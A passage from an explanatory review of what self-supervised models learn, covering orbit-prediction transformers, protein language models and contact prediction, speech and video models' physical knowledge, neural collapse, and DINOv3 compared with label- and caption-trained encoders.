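A planet's path around a much heavier sun barely depends on the planet's mass, so no model could infer the size of the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the model two true forces from each test system. Because the masses were fixed, a model that had learned the inverse-square law could have calculated the other forces from the changing distance. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the results were just as poor. To check the method, they gave a simple nearest-neighbour predictor the true states and the same force data. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

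The experiment is strong evidence that this transformer didn't learn Newtonian mechanics in a form it could reuse, but it doesn't show that models can never learn reusable mechanics through prediction. Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the team was asking whether models had done so yet, not whether they could.

### Reruns with other encodings and architectures

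In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the bins. Each bin starts with its own random vector, so the network must learn that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. They found that in the trained orbit model released by Vafa's team, a linear probe could explain only about 86% of the variation in the coordinates that the bins stood for. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds, which makes it hard to compute the distance that Newton's law requires. In smaller experiments, reducing the number of bins improved the map more than widening the network did.

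Liu and colleagues then dropped the bins and trained transformers to output coordinates directly. Vafa and colleagues had also tried this and found that it worked less well than bins. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the earlier positions during training taught the model to cope with its own errors, and it then predicted better than the best models with bins at every dataset size Liu and colleagues tried.

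Better predictions still didn't produce Newton's law. When the model could see 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the parameters of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When it could see only two positions, the results reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Newton's equation shows why two positions favour the force. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

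$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\,\frac{GM\,r_t}{\|r_t\|^3},$$

where $r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun, $M$ is the sun's mass and $G$ is the gravitational constant. The last term is the acceleration due to gravity, and the model needs it to predict the next position. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The longer context also gave more accurate forecasts, so lower prediction error favoured Kepler's approach over Newton's.

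This improves on the original result, but the test was easier. Every orbit had the same time step and the same value of $GM$, so the acceleration depended only on position. Liu and colleagues probed for the force but did not test whether the model could apply it to a new task after fine-tuning.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and next-token prediction but added a fine-tuning test. They fine-tuned each model on 25 forces per orbit and measured the cosine between the predicted and true force directions, where 1 is perfect. The plain next-token model averaged 0.337 over 16 orbits. Another model, which used positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its own representation of a planet would change from one moment to the next, averaged 0.544. Without further fine-tuning, it also did better than the plain model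 when the orbits were more elongated (0.508 against 0.308) or the star's mass was doubled (0.413 against 0.271).

The extra objective used no force labels, so the gain came from the position data. But the gain was only partial, and the force results for this model come from one training run. They concern the direction of the force, which always points towards the star, and do not show whether the model had learned how the force changes with mass.

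Researchers can recover physical laws from networks with more physics built in. According to *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), Newton's law can be recovered from a graph network that represents bodies and the forces between pairs of them. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network whose designers built in the general form of mechanics and left it to learn the particular law from accelerations, which were computed from successive positions in simulated trajectories. Symbolic regression recovered the correct form of a force that acts among three bodies together. Two searches gave coefficients of 3.02 and 3.01, close to the true value of 3.

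### When prediction leads to the rules

The Othello and orbit models differ mainly in whether they had a shortcut for making predictions. In the middle of an Othello game, a model can't reliably list the legal moves without tracking who owns the discs around the empty squares. An orbit is an ellipse, so a model can predict it without computing a force. Shortcuts also seem to appear in Othello as the board fills up and the full position matters less.

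What a network can access and store also affects this. A transformer can look back at the whole sequence for every prediction, so it doesn't have to maintain a single up-to-date state. This may be why it did worse than the recurrent networks on the lattice. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that ordinary next-token training doesn't inherently encourage transformers to compress the past into states that change by consistent rules. They add an objective that trains the model to predict its next internal state from the current one and the next token, and report more compact representations and better planning.

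Recording actions in the data doesn't remove the shortcuts either. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied models that predict the effects of actions in simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. TD-MPC2, which also learns from rewards, could do well from images even when it predicted future states poorly. When they removed the parts trained on rewards and planned with the predictions alone, it did much worse on the pendulum and cart tasks. LeWM, which learns only by self-supervised prediction and then uses its predictions to plan, didn't predict accurately enough from images to earn high rewards. Velocity, which a single image doesn't show, was a recurring weakness.

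Interventions in the data can therefore make the true rules identifiable, but a model learns them only if its objective and architecture make them the best available way to predict. Held-out examples from the same source may not show whether it has learned them. For example, a model that has learned only that orbits are ellipses can predict ordinary orbits as well as one that has learned the inverse-square force, but its predictions fail once a second large body or a rocket engine disturbs the planet.

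## Models trained on proteins, speech and video

Researchers can't check a model trained on natural data against rules they wrote themselves, but they can choose data in which nobody has described the property they want to test. A database of protein sequences contains strings of letters but not the proteins' folded shapes. A recording of speech contains words but doesn't describe where the speaker's tongue was, and silent footage of someone cooking doesn't state that a bowl still exists when a hand hides it. People collected the sequences and pointed the cameras, but they didn't record these properties, so a model trained on such data that represents one of them can't have copied it from text or labels.

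### Hidden amino acids

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a compact shape. Biologists write each of the 20 standard amino acids as a letter. Protein language models such as ESM-2 learn from these strings of letters as BERT learns from text, by predicting hidden letters from the rest. ESMC, a model of this kind from the research organisation Biohub (2026), was trained on about 2.8 billion sequences.

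Folding brings together residues (the individual amino acids of a chain) that are far apart in the sequence. Suppose residues 30 and 90 touch and attract each other because one is positively charged and the other negatively charged. A mutation that reverses the charge at 30 weakens the protein unless a second mutation reverses the charge at 90. Most related proteins that survive evolution therefore have opposite charges at these two positions. If 90% do, and both arrangements are equally common, seeing residue 30 lowers the best possible loss for the charge at residue 90 from 0.693 to 0.325, as in the earlier example of two linked coins. Masked prediction thus rewards a model for representing which positions depend on each other, although the training data contain no contact labels.

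Two residues can also vary together without touching. If residue 90 touches residue 150 as well, with the same 90% rule, then residues 30 and 150 have the same charge 82% of the time. Classical methods separate direct links from indirect ones using an alignment, a table with one related protein in each row and matching positions in each column. The simplest method inverts the covariance matrix of the columns. In this example, the inverse has a zero for residues 30 and 150, so only the two real contacts remain.

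### Reading contacts from a protein model

Biologists usually say two residues are in contact if they lie within 8 or 10 ångströms of each other (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The standard test covers contacts between residues about 24 or more places apart in the chain. For a protein with $L$ residues, researchers take the model's $L/2$ most confident predictions and report the share that are correct.

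In 2021 Rives and colleagues showed that a model trained on 250 million protein sequences had learned about protein structure, and Rao and colleagues found a simple way to read contacts from its attention. For a protein of length $L$, each attention head produces an $L \times L$ table of how strongly each position draws on every other, which is the same shape as a contact map. According to Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, Rao and colleagues fitted a regression to the 660 heads of ESM-1b. The regression used only about 102 of them, and 53.3% of its top predictions were correct. A plain average of the ten best heads did better. Both methods need some known contacts to select the heads, although ten proteins with known structures were enough in Thorstenson's tests.

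Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, removed even that requirement. Their method, the categorical Jacobian, replaces the amino acid at position $i$ with another one, $a'$, and measures how the model's score for each amino acid $a$ changes at every other position $j$:

$$J[i,a',j,a] = \text{score}_{\,i\to a'}[j,a] - \text{score}_{\text{original}}[j,a].$$

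The method centres these values, squares them, sums them over all pairs of amino acids and takes the square root, giving one number for each pair of positions. A final correction subtracts the background level of positions that respond to everything. The pairs with the highest numbers are the predicted contacts. Known structures are needed only to check the predictions.

On 1,431 proteins, 80% of the top predictions from ESM-2 were correct, compared with 67% for the inverse-covariance method and 87% for a contact predictor trained on known structures. So most of what the supervised predictor could find could already be recovered from ESM-2 after masked prediction. The contact signal may depend on training a model to fill gaps using the sequence on both sides. Thorstenson found that the signal disappeared in the two next-token protein models he tested, but those models also differed from the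 others in several ways.

### The motif-storage objection

Zhang and colleagues compared three explanations for how ESM-2 predicts contacts: it had learned the physics of folding, it had stored separate statistics for each protein family about which sequences go together, or it had stored such statistics for pairs of motifs (short stretches of sequence that recur in many proteins).

The evidence suggests that ESM-2 hasn't learned the physics of protein folding. It is more accurate on proteins with many relatives in its training data, which shouldn't matter to a model that had learned how folding works. Zhang and colleagues also examined 18 isoforms, altered versions of a protein that arise when a cell skips part of a gene. One isoform of human myoglobin lacks two of the protein's helices. ESMFold, which predicts structures from ESM-2's representations, predicted that the rest would have almost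 the same shape as in the complete protein, with an average deviation of 0.81 ångströms. That shape exposes water-repelling residues that the missing helices would have covered, so the real isoform is probably unfolded or folded differently. AlphaFold2, which learned from measured structures and takes an alignment of related sequences as input, made the same error. However, nobody has measured the shapes of these isoforms, so the argument rests on the predicted shapes being physically implausible.

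To choose between the other two explanations, the researchers hid all of a protein except two segments of 11 residues that touch when it folds. They then revealed more of the sequence and recorded when ESM-2 predicted the contact again. For segments close together in the chain, revealing about 16 neighbouring residues on each side restored half of the contacts. This worked roughly three times as well as revealing the same number of residues at random. The recovery was often abrupt. In the starch-binding protein SusD, the model missed a contact between two helices when 13 neighbours were visible on each side and recovered it completely with 14.

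That pattern is consistent with a model that recognises a pair of motifs and then retrieves their usual relationship. Zhang and colleagues also estimated that storing every pairwise coupling for about 20,000 protein families would take 261 billion parameters, while storing only those for about four contacts per residue would take 4 billion. ESM-2 improves little beyond about 3 billion parameters. The similarity to the 4 billion estimate is suggestive, but it shows only that the model could hold the smaller set of couplings. The experiment doesn't rule out that the model also recognises complete folds.

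For proteins, then, the claim that a model looks up stored information is at least partly right. But ESM-2 learned the motifs it stores, and which of them touch, from amino acid sequences preserved by evolution, not from human labels.

A model that stores motifs should do worse on unfamiliar proteins. Thorstenson tested this with 29 proteins that had no close match in the sequence database and whose structures appeared after ESM-2's training data was assembled. Precision fell by 30 to 36 percentage points. The new proteins were also harder, so this is an upper limit on how much familiarity had helped.

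### Renaming the amino acids

In *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, Batra and Keluskar (2026) renamed every amino acid consistently throughout a protein family, so that, for example, every A became a W and every W a K. The same positions still vary together, so a method that calculates contacts from an alignment must give the same answer as before. The classical methods did, but ESM-2 with 650 million parameters kept only 1.5% of its original contact predictions on average over nine proteins.

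The model kept 65.5% of its contacts when the renaming swapped only chemically similar amino acids. On the protein cytochrome c, a chemically similar renaming and a set of random substitutions changed the same 76 of 104 positions, but the model kept 69.9% of its contacts after the first and 1.3% after the second. The number of changed letters therefore can't explain the difference. The training data had no labels showing which amino acids are chemically alike, so the model must have inferred this from how evolution substitutes them. The protection varied between proteins and was only 7.1% for protein G.

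Batra and Keluskar conclude that the models rely on the identities of the amino acids and don't work out contacts purely from how positions vary together. They are right, but the test is harsher on ESM-2 than on the classical methods, which estimate their statistics again from the renamed alignment. ESM-2 sees one protein at a time and has to use what it learned about the original letters. A reader of English would have similar trouble with a text in which every letter stood for another. The same model trained from the start on renamed sequences should learn the same contacts, because masked prediction treats all letters alike. MSA Transformer is a fairer case because it reads a whole alignment as input and could in principle have worked out the contacts afresh, but it kept only 14.7%.

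### Features inside protein models

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to study how the motif statistics work. These networks re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues (2025) chose two proteins that show the abrupt jumps that Zhang and colleagues had found. In one of them, MetXA, revealing two more residues raised the recovery of a contact from 0.02 to 0.58. The researchers then reset individual features to their values from before the two residues were revealed and checked whether recovery of the contact fell again.

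Only 2,401 feature-position combinations, 0.022% of the total, were enough to preserve 70% of the recovery. In layer 4, the important features responded to small patterns, such as an isoleucine two places further along. In layers 8 and 12, they included features for protein domains, larger units that fold by themselves. Blocking the early features interfered with the later ones, so the model may store information at two levels, with motifs triggering recognition of something closer to a protein family. Some important domain features were for domains that MetXA doesn't contain, and removing these did more damage than removing features for domains it does contain. The sparse autoencoders also failed to capture some of the activity, and two proteins chosen for their sudden jumps may not be typical.

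In a preliminary experiment on the smallest ESM-2 model, described in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026), weakening one feature changed the predicted contacts roughly in proportion to the weakening. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports that protein models can also detect repeated segments within a protein, even when mutations have made the copies differ. This involves comparing two parts of a new sequence, so these models learn more than stored motifs.

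Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* describes about 16,000 features from ESMC. An automated system wrote a description of each one by matching it to known biology in protein databases, so human knowledge came in after training, as it does with a probe. Biohub claims more broadly that ESMC has internalised the rules of protein biology. Its best evidence is a set of newly designed proteins that bind to medical targets. The compact designs had little similarity to known sequences, and 36% to 88% of them worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. But the designs came from ESMFold2, a second network that turns ESMC's representations into three-dimensional structures, and networks of that type learn from measured structures. The result shows that the representations are useful, but not how much of the success came from masked prediction.

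Similarity between proteins of the same family is much weaker evidence than contacts. *Disentangling Protein Family Signals in Protein Language Models* compared real sequences from six families with copies whose amino acids were shuffled. In four models, the shuffled copies were often as similar to each other as the real sequences. The mixture of amino acids could explain that result, but it can't explain contacts, which depend on position.

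### Building targets from sound

Recorded speech isn't divided into letters that training could hide, so the developers of a speech model first have to construct a target for it to predict. In wav2vec 2.0, which Baevski and colleagues introduced in 2020, a network turns the sound wave into one vector for every 20 milliseconds. Training hides about half of these vectors, in stretches, and a transformer uses the surrounding sound to predict a code for each hidden one. Another module creates the code for each time step by picking one entry from each of two learned lists of 320, which allows 102,400 combinations.

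The model is trained with the same kind of contrastive loss as SimCLR to pick the true code from 101 candidates at each hidden step. The 100 wrong candidates come from other hidden moments in the same recording, so recognising the voice or the room helps little. The model does better by representing what sound belongs at that moment. An extra penalty keeps it from using only a few codes, which would be a form of collapse.

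HuBERT (Hsu et al., 2021) creates its training targets from untranscribed speech, in a separate step from learning to predict them. An ordinary clustering program first sorts short frames of sound into 100 groups by their frequency content, and a model learns to predict the group numbers of masked frames. The groups are crude, but similar sounds tend to get the same number. The program then clusters the trained model's internal representations into 500 groups, and a new model learns to predict those.

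A linear probe could partly identify speech sounds from the representations of van den Oord and colleagues' early contrastive model. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) found that acoustic detail came first in the layers of wav2vec 2.0, followed by speech sounds and then words. The last layers became more like the input again, which fits the training task of identifying a piece of the original sound.

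Tongue position is a better test of what a model can learn from sound alone, because recordings capture only the tongue's acoustic effects. In *Evidence of Vocal Tract Articulation in Self-Supervised Learning of Speech*, Cho and colleagues (2023) used data from speakers with small sensors on the tongue, lips and jaw. A linear probe predicted the sensors' movements from self-supervised representations with an average correlation of up to 0.81. Five minutes of sensor data were enough to reach 0.77. In a 2024 follow-up, some of the same researchers found that a simple linear adjustment let a probe work for other speakers, including speakers of other languages.

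A correlation of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. It also doesn't show that the model represents a vocal tract. Each speech sound has a typical tongue position, so a probe could achieve much of this correlation by identifying the sound and predicting that position. The models seem to organise words more by sound than by meaning. Choi and colleagues (2024) found that words that sound nearly alike had more similar representations than words that mean the same.

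### Surprise at impossible events

Video allows a test of something less tied to the signal's surface, such as whether objects continue to exist when hidden. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, studied V-JEPA, a JEPA that predicts the representations of hidden regions of a video. With $V$ for the visible part and $H$ for the hidden part, it minimises

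$$\left\| p(f(V)) - \bar f(H) \right\|_1,$$

where $f$ is the context encoder, $p$ the predictor and $\bar f$ the moving-average target encoder. The vertical bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences.

Garrido and colleagues then borrowed the violation-of-expectation test from research on infants. Babies tend to look longer at an event that shouldn't be possible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts. To apply the test to V-JEPA, the researchers gave it the first frames of a clip, had it predict the representation of the following frames, and measured the error, which they call surprise. For two matched videos, one possible and one impossible, V-JEPA passes if its error is higher for the impossible one. It had no training on the task or on the test videos.

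V-JEPA's best version identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Guessing gives 50% on each. V-JEPA was the only method tested that clearly beat untrained networks on all three. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two models that combine language with video did only slightly better than untrained networks. For every method, the researchers chose the number of context frames that gave the best score, so all the figures are somewhat inflated.

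Untrained networks are a necessary control because a benchmark can contain visual differences that have nothing to do with physics. They scored 58.4%, for example, on GRASP's test of whether an unsupported object falls. Garrido and colleagues trained five smaller V-JEPA models on instructional videos and compared them with 20 untrained networks. The table gives the average accuracy for the properties with a significant gain.

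| Benchmark and property | V-JEPA | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IntPhys, hidden objects persist | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys, objects move continuously | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys, objects keep their shape | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP, hidden objects persist | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP, objects move continuously | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP, unsupported objects fall | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP, gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
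| GRASP, inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel, hidden objects persist | 72.1% | 52.5% |

V-JEPA showed no significant gain on GRASP for collisions, solidity or objects keeping their colour, or on InfLevel for gravity or solidity. It did best on the properties of single objects and worst when two objects interacted. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions are rare in the training videos and that the model's frame rate may be too low for collisions. V-JEPA also processes only three or four seconds of video at a time.

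The details of the masking had little effect on the IntPhys score. Hiding random parts of the video lowered it by only about 5 points, although the same change lowers scores on recognising actions by about 20. Hiding the end of the clip, which resembles the test more closely, didn't help. The choice of videos mattered more. Models trained only on short clips of people handling objects stayed near chance. The instructional videos worked best, and 128 hours of them were enough for over 70% on every IntPhys property. A model with 115 million parameters still scored above 85%. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire such expectations without built-in knowledge of objects, contrary to one influential theory of how infants acquire them.

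### Harder scenes and the limits of visual data

Several of the same researchers then built a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), with realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of sight. Each scene has four videos. For example, in one video a silver ball rolls down a clear path, and in another a brick blocks the path and the ball changes course. The other two swap the outcomes, so the ball passes through the brick or swerves around nothing. Each movement is therefore possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model can't succeed by preferring one movement.

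| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA's score fell from 98.3% in simple scenes to about 54% in realistic ones, so what it had learned about objects barely carried over. Limited memory could explain part of the drop, because an object may stay hidden for longer than the model's clip lasts. V-JEPA 2 trained on far more video and did only slightly better.

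In the opinion paper *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) asked whether the problem was the kind of video. Infants learn about objects from much less visual experience than V-JEPA 2 had, and they see it from their own point of view. The researchers trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn on the heads of three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, which is chance. In their tests, V-JEPA 2 scored 52%, and a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of instructional videos scored 54%. They argue that more video, or video closer to what a child sees, may not be enough, and that a model may also have to learn from its own movements and their effects.

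The experiment gives only limited support to that argument. When every model scores near chance, the test can't show whether one kind of video is better than another. The low scores could also come from the architecture, its short memory or the way the test measures surprise. Su and colleagues point out that SAYCam holds only a small part of what a child sees. Their result does count against the hope that natural footage from a child's viewpoint would be enough to close the gap.

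### What prediction error measures

A physically ordinary event can also be hard to predict. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) used scenes of a falling ball to separate physical impossibility from difficulty of prediction. Half of the scenes had a solid platform below the ball, and the other half had an opening. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping there is physically possible only with the platform, and falling past that height only with the opening.

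V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, both over the opening and on the platform. It therefore appeared to detect the violation over the opening, but on the platform it gave the higher error to the possible event. With one fixed threshold for calling an event impossible, its accuracy was 80.7% over the opening and 27.1% on the platform, or 53.9% overall. Its error seems to have depended on how the ball moved, not on whether the movement was possible. The four-video design of IntPhys and IntPhys 2 guards against this, since a fixed preference for one outcome would score about 50%. V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys can't come from such a preference alone, but a high error in a single video is poor evidence that the model has detected anything impossible.

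A probe tests a model's representations without using its prediction error. When Hristov and colleagues trained linear probes on frozen representations from IntPhys 2, the probe on V-JEPA 2 told possible from impossible events with 57.9% accuracy, compared with 49.2% for VideoMAE2 and 50.0% for simple pixel statistics. Probes could tell which visual alteration a video had undergone with 97.7% accuracy. So V-JEPA 2's representations contain a little information about physical possibility that a linear probe can read, and the error measure doesn't fully explain the weak benchmark score. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that predictions from the middle layers of V-JEPA 2's encoder distinguished the IntPhys videos better than predictions from its final layers.

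Averaging the error over a whole video can hide where it comes from. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) marked the place and time of each violation and compared the error there with the error over the full video. For a V-JEPA model early in its training on children's head-camera footage, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. That model was correct on less than half of the pairs by either measure, so some of the disagreement is noise. But the choice of measure also changed the results of finished models. On one test of continuous motion, counting only the error at the violation lowered the accuracy of the model trained on SAYCam from about 80% to 54%, and raised that of a larger V-JEPA from about 68% to 73%. So some correct answers came from parts of the picture where nothing impossible had happened.

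Models that also receive actions allow a first test of whether movement helps. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that its model, LeWM, makes larger prediction errors when an object in a simple simulation suddenly jumps to another place. A jump also changes the picture, so *Two Actions from One State* (2026) compared it with a change of colour, which breaks no law of motion. In a simulation with two rooms, LeWM's error after a jump was only 1.3 times its error after a colour change. The ratio was 7.5 for Fork-JEPA, which learns by comparing the results of different actions from the same starting point. The gap was smaller in the other two simulations, where Fork-JEPA's ratios were 3.4 and 3.0 and LeWM's were 2.5 and 1.9. Training on the effects of actions can therefore make the error more specific to impossible movement, at least in small simulated worlds where the object stays in view.

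## Comparisons with training on fixed label sets

Models trained on proteins, speech and video learn a good deal without labels, but we can't tell from those experiments how labels would have changed what they learned. Researchers study this by comparing self-supervised networks with networks trained on a fixed list of classes or on captions that people wrote.

### What a class label rewards

In a typical image classifier, an encoder turns a picture into a vector $z$, and the last layer has one weight vector $w_y$ for each class. The probability of class $y$ is

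$$p(y\mid z)=\frac{\exp(w_y^\top z)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k^\top z)},$$

and the loss is cross-entropy, as in masked prediction. Once the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. Knowing the dog's pose could lower it by 0.01 at most, and so could knowing its breed, unless the list separates breeds. The background helps only as far as it predicts the class, as a lawn might.

In the earlier example of red and blue squares and circles, suppose the labels give only the shape. Colour doesn't help predict the label, so an encoder trained on these labels gains nothing by using one of its two outputs for colour. An encoder trained to match views would use its second output for colour.

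A label-trained network can still keep information that is irrelevant to the labels. Adding the same number to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so with 1,000 classes at most 999 directions in $z$ affect the loss. If $z$ has 2,048 entries, the other directions, at least 1,049 of them, could hold information about pose without increasing the loss.

### Neural collapse

In 2020 Papyan and colleagues described an effect they called neural collapse, which can occur when training continues long after a network has learned to classify its training examples. Unlike the collapse of self-supervised training, it leaves each class with its own representation. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists three parts: the vectors of each class gather at the class average, the averages spread out as evenly as possible, and the classifier's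 weights line up with those averages.

For $C$ classes, an even spread means that all the averages, measured from their common centre, have the same length and that any two of them satisfy

$$\cos(\mu_a,\mu_b) = -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

With three classes, the average vectors are 120 degrees apart. With 1,000 classes, the cosine between any two is about −0.001, so they are almost at right angles. "Husky" is then exactly as far from "malamute" as from "teapot", and all images of huskies have the same vector, whatever the dogs are doing. Training leads to this arrangement because the loss keeps falling as the probability of the true class rises from 0.99 to 0.999 and beyond. If the vectors' length is limited, the loss is lowest when all images in a class share the vector that is best placed for that class.

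Ordinary training often stops well short of full collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) found clear collapse on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, where the spread within a class was less than a thousandth of the length of the class average. It did not find full collapse in large-scale training, and notes that strong augmentation adds variation within each class. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps in an image network or in BERT, each tested on two datasets.

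*BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model that trained extensively on species labels and still kept differences between individuals of the same species, in directions at right angles to those that separate species. In the usual theory of collapse, training can place the class prototypes freely. The theory also tends to assume equally common classes and fewer classes than dimensions. A large collection of species is far from meeting those conditions.

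When collapse occurs, it seems to hurt transfer, the use of a representation for a new task. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) found that representations with no variation within classes had the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compared two layers of the same network, the encoder's output and a projector that follows it. Training used 100 ImageNet classes and a final classifier that was either trainable or fixed in the evenly spread arrangement. NC1 measures variation within classes relative to variation between them, so a low value means more collapse.

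| Final classifier and layer | NC1 | Error on the training classes | Average error on eight other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, projector | 0.09 | 13.6% | 84.4% |
| Fixed, encoder | 3.79 | 16.4% | 57.4% |
| Trainable, projector | 0.39 | 12.6% | 66.4% |
| Trainable, encoder | 2.18 | 15.5% | 41.9% |

In both networks, the more collapsed layer was slightly better on the classes it had trained on and much worse on everything else. But the encoder under the trainable classifier transferred better than the one under the fixed classifier, even though it was more collapsed, so collapse can't be the only influence on transfer. A projector is also closer to the original task than an encoder is.

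### Bits per example

A common argument for self-supervised training is that it gets more information out of each example. A label from a list of 1,000 classes supplies at most $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits. A BERT passage of full length has about 77 hidden tokens, each from a vocabulary of 30,000, so its targets supply at most

$$77 \times \log_2 30{,}000 \approx 77 \times 14.87 \approx 1{,}145 \text{ bits}.$$

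In SimCLR, picking the right view from 8,191 candidates supplies at most 13 bits of information. The labels of all 1,281,167 images in the standard ImageNet training set contain at most 12.8 million bits, or 1.6 megabytes.

These figures are upper bounds. A target reaches its bound only if every answer is equally likely and nothing in the input helps to predict it, so a model could learn nothing from such a target. The hidden tokens in a passage of random tokens, for example, would supply the full 1,145 bits. In the four-word language of skiing and surfing, the bound for a hidden word is 2 bits, but the season, which is the only thing to learn, accounts for only 0.28 bits.

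One bit of information from a label can also be more useful than one bit from text, because people choose the classes to mark distinctions they care about. A hidden token may only show whether the author wrote "big" or "large".

The comparison explains why a classifier can stop learning much from labels. When it already gives the right class a probability of 0.99, the label adds only 0.0145 bits of information. Even an accurate language model still gives some hidden words a low probability, and some of those words reflect regularities it hasn't learned.

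### DINOv3 against labels and captions

For years, self-supervised image models were clearly worse than supervised ones at naming objects. According to Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, the best linear probe on a self-supervised encoder reached 38.2% accuracy on ImageNet in 2018, when supervised networks were already above 80%. The self-supervised figure rose to 75.3% in 2020, 86.5% in 2023 and 88.4% with DINOv3. Models and datasets also became much larger over those years, so the improvement isn't due to the training objective alone.

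DINOv3 is a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters. It cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), it was trained on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. During training, a student network receives two large crops and eight small crops of an image and learns to match a teacher network's output for the large ones. The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's. Training also hides some patches from the student, which learns to predict the teacher's output for them. DINOv3 therefore combines view matching with masked prediction.

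Siméoni and colleagues compared it with two models that learned to match images with captions, the method that CLIP made popular in 2021. They froze all the encoders and put linear probes on top. The segmentation probe assigns a category to each part of a scene, and its score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. The depth probe estimates how far away each part of an indoor scene is. The table also includes ViT-22B, a 22-billion-parameter model trained on labelled images, whose developers tested it slightly differently.

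| Model | Training signal | ImageNet classes | Plant and animal species | Segmentation (ADE20k) | Depth error (NYUv2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 88.4% | 89.8% | 55.9 | 0.309 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 87.3% | 86.1% | 49.5 | 0.372 |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 89.3% | 87.0% | 38.9 | 0.590 |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 89.1% | 82.7% | 42.7 | 0.494 |
| ViT-22B | Class labels | 89.5% | – | – | – |

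Models trained on labels or captions still did slightly better at recognizing ImageNet classes. On ObjectNet, a deliberately difficult set of photographs of objects, DINOv3 scored 79.0%, behind the Perception Encoder's 80.2% and ahead of ViT-22B's 74.3%. DINOv3 led by a wide margin on tasks that depend on where things are, which class labels don't record and captions seldom describe in detail.

DINOv3 was also much better than caption-trained models at recognising specific places. On a test of matching modern street views of Amsterdam with archive photographs of the same places, DINOv3 scored 56.5, while the best caption-trained model scored 23.1. "A canal house" is an accurate caption for thousands of buildings, so a model can match images to captions well without learning to tell those buildings apart.

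The caption-trained models were clearly more accurate on images with writing in them. The Perception Encoder scored 94.8% on traffic signs and 99.0% on one set of logos, compared with 87.5% and 86.3% for DINOv3. Siméoni and colleagues attribute this to the lack of paired text in DINOv3's training, which makes it harder to learn what written characters stand for.

A frozen DINOv3 encoder with a trained decoder matched the best published segmentation score on ADE20k, 63.0, which earlier systems had reached by fine-tuning the whole network. The decoder learned from human annotations, so the names and boundaries of the categories came from people even though the encoder's features didn't.

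These models differ in size, training images and computation as well as their targets. The largest Perception Encoder, for example, trained on 86 billion image–text samples. The table shows that a model can reach this level without labels or captions, but it can't show how much of any difference comes from leaving them out.

### The same images with and without captions

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of model on the same 2 billion web images to separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. CLIP used the images with their captions, while DINOv2's method and MAE, a masked autoencoder that hides patches and reconstructs their pixels, used only the images. The models used vision transformers of matching sizes.

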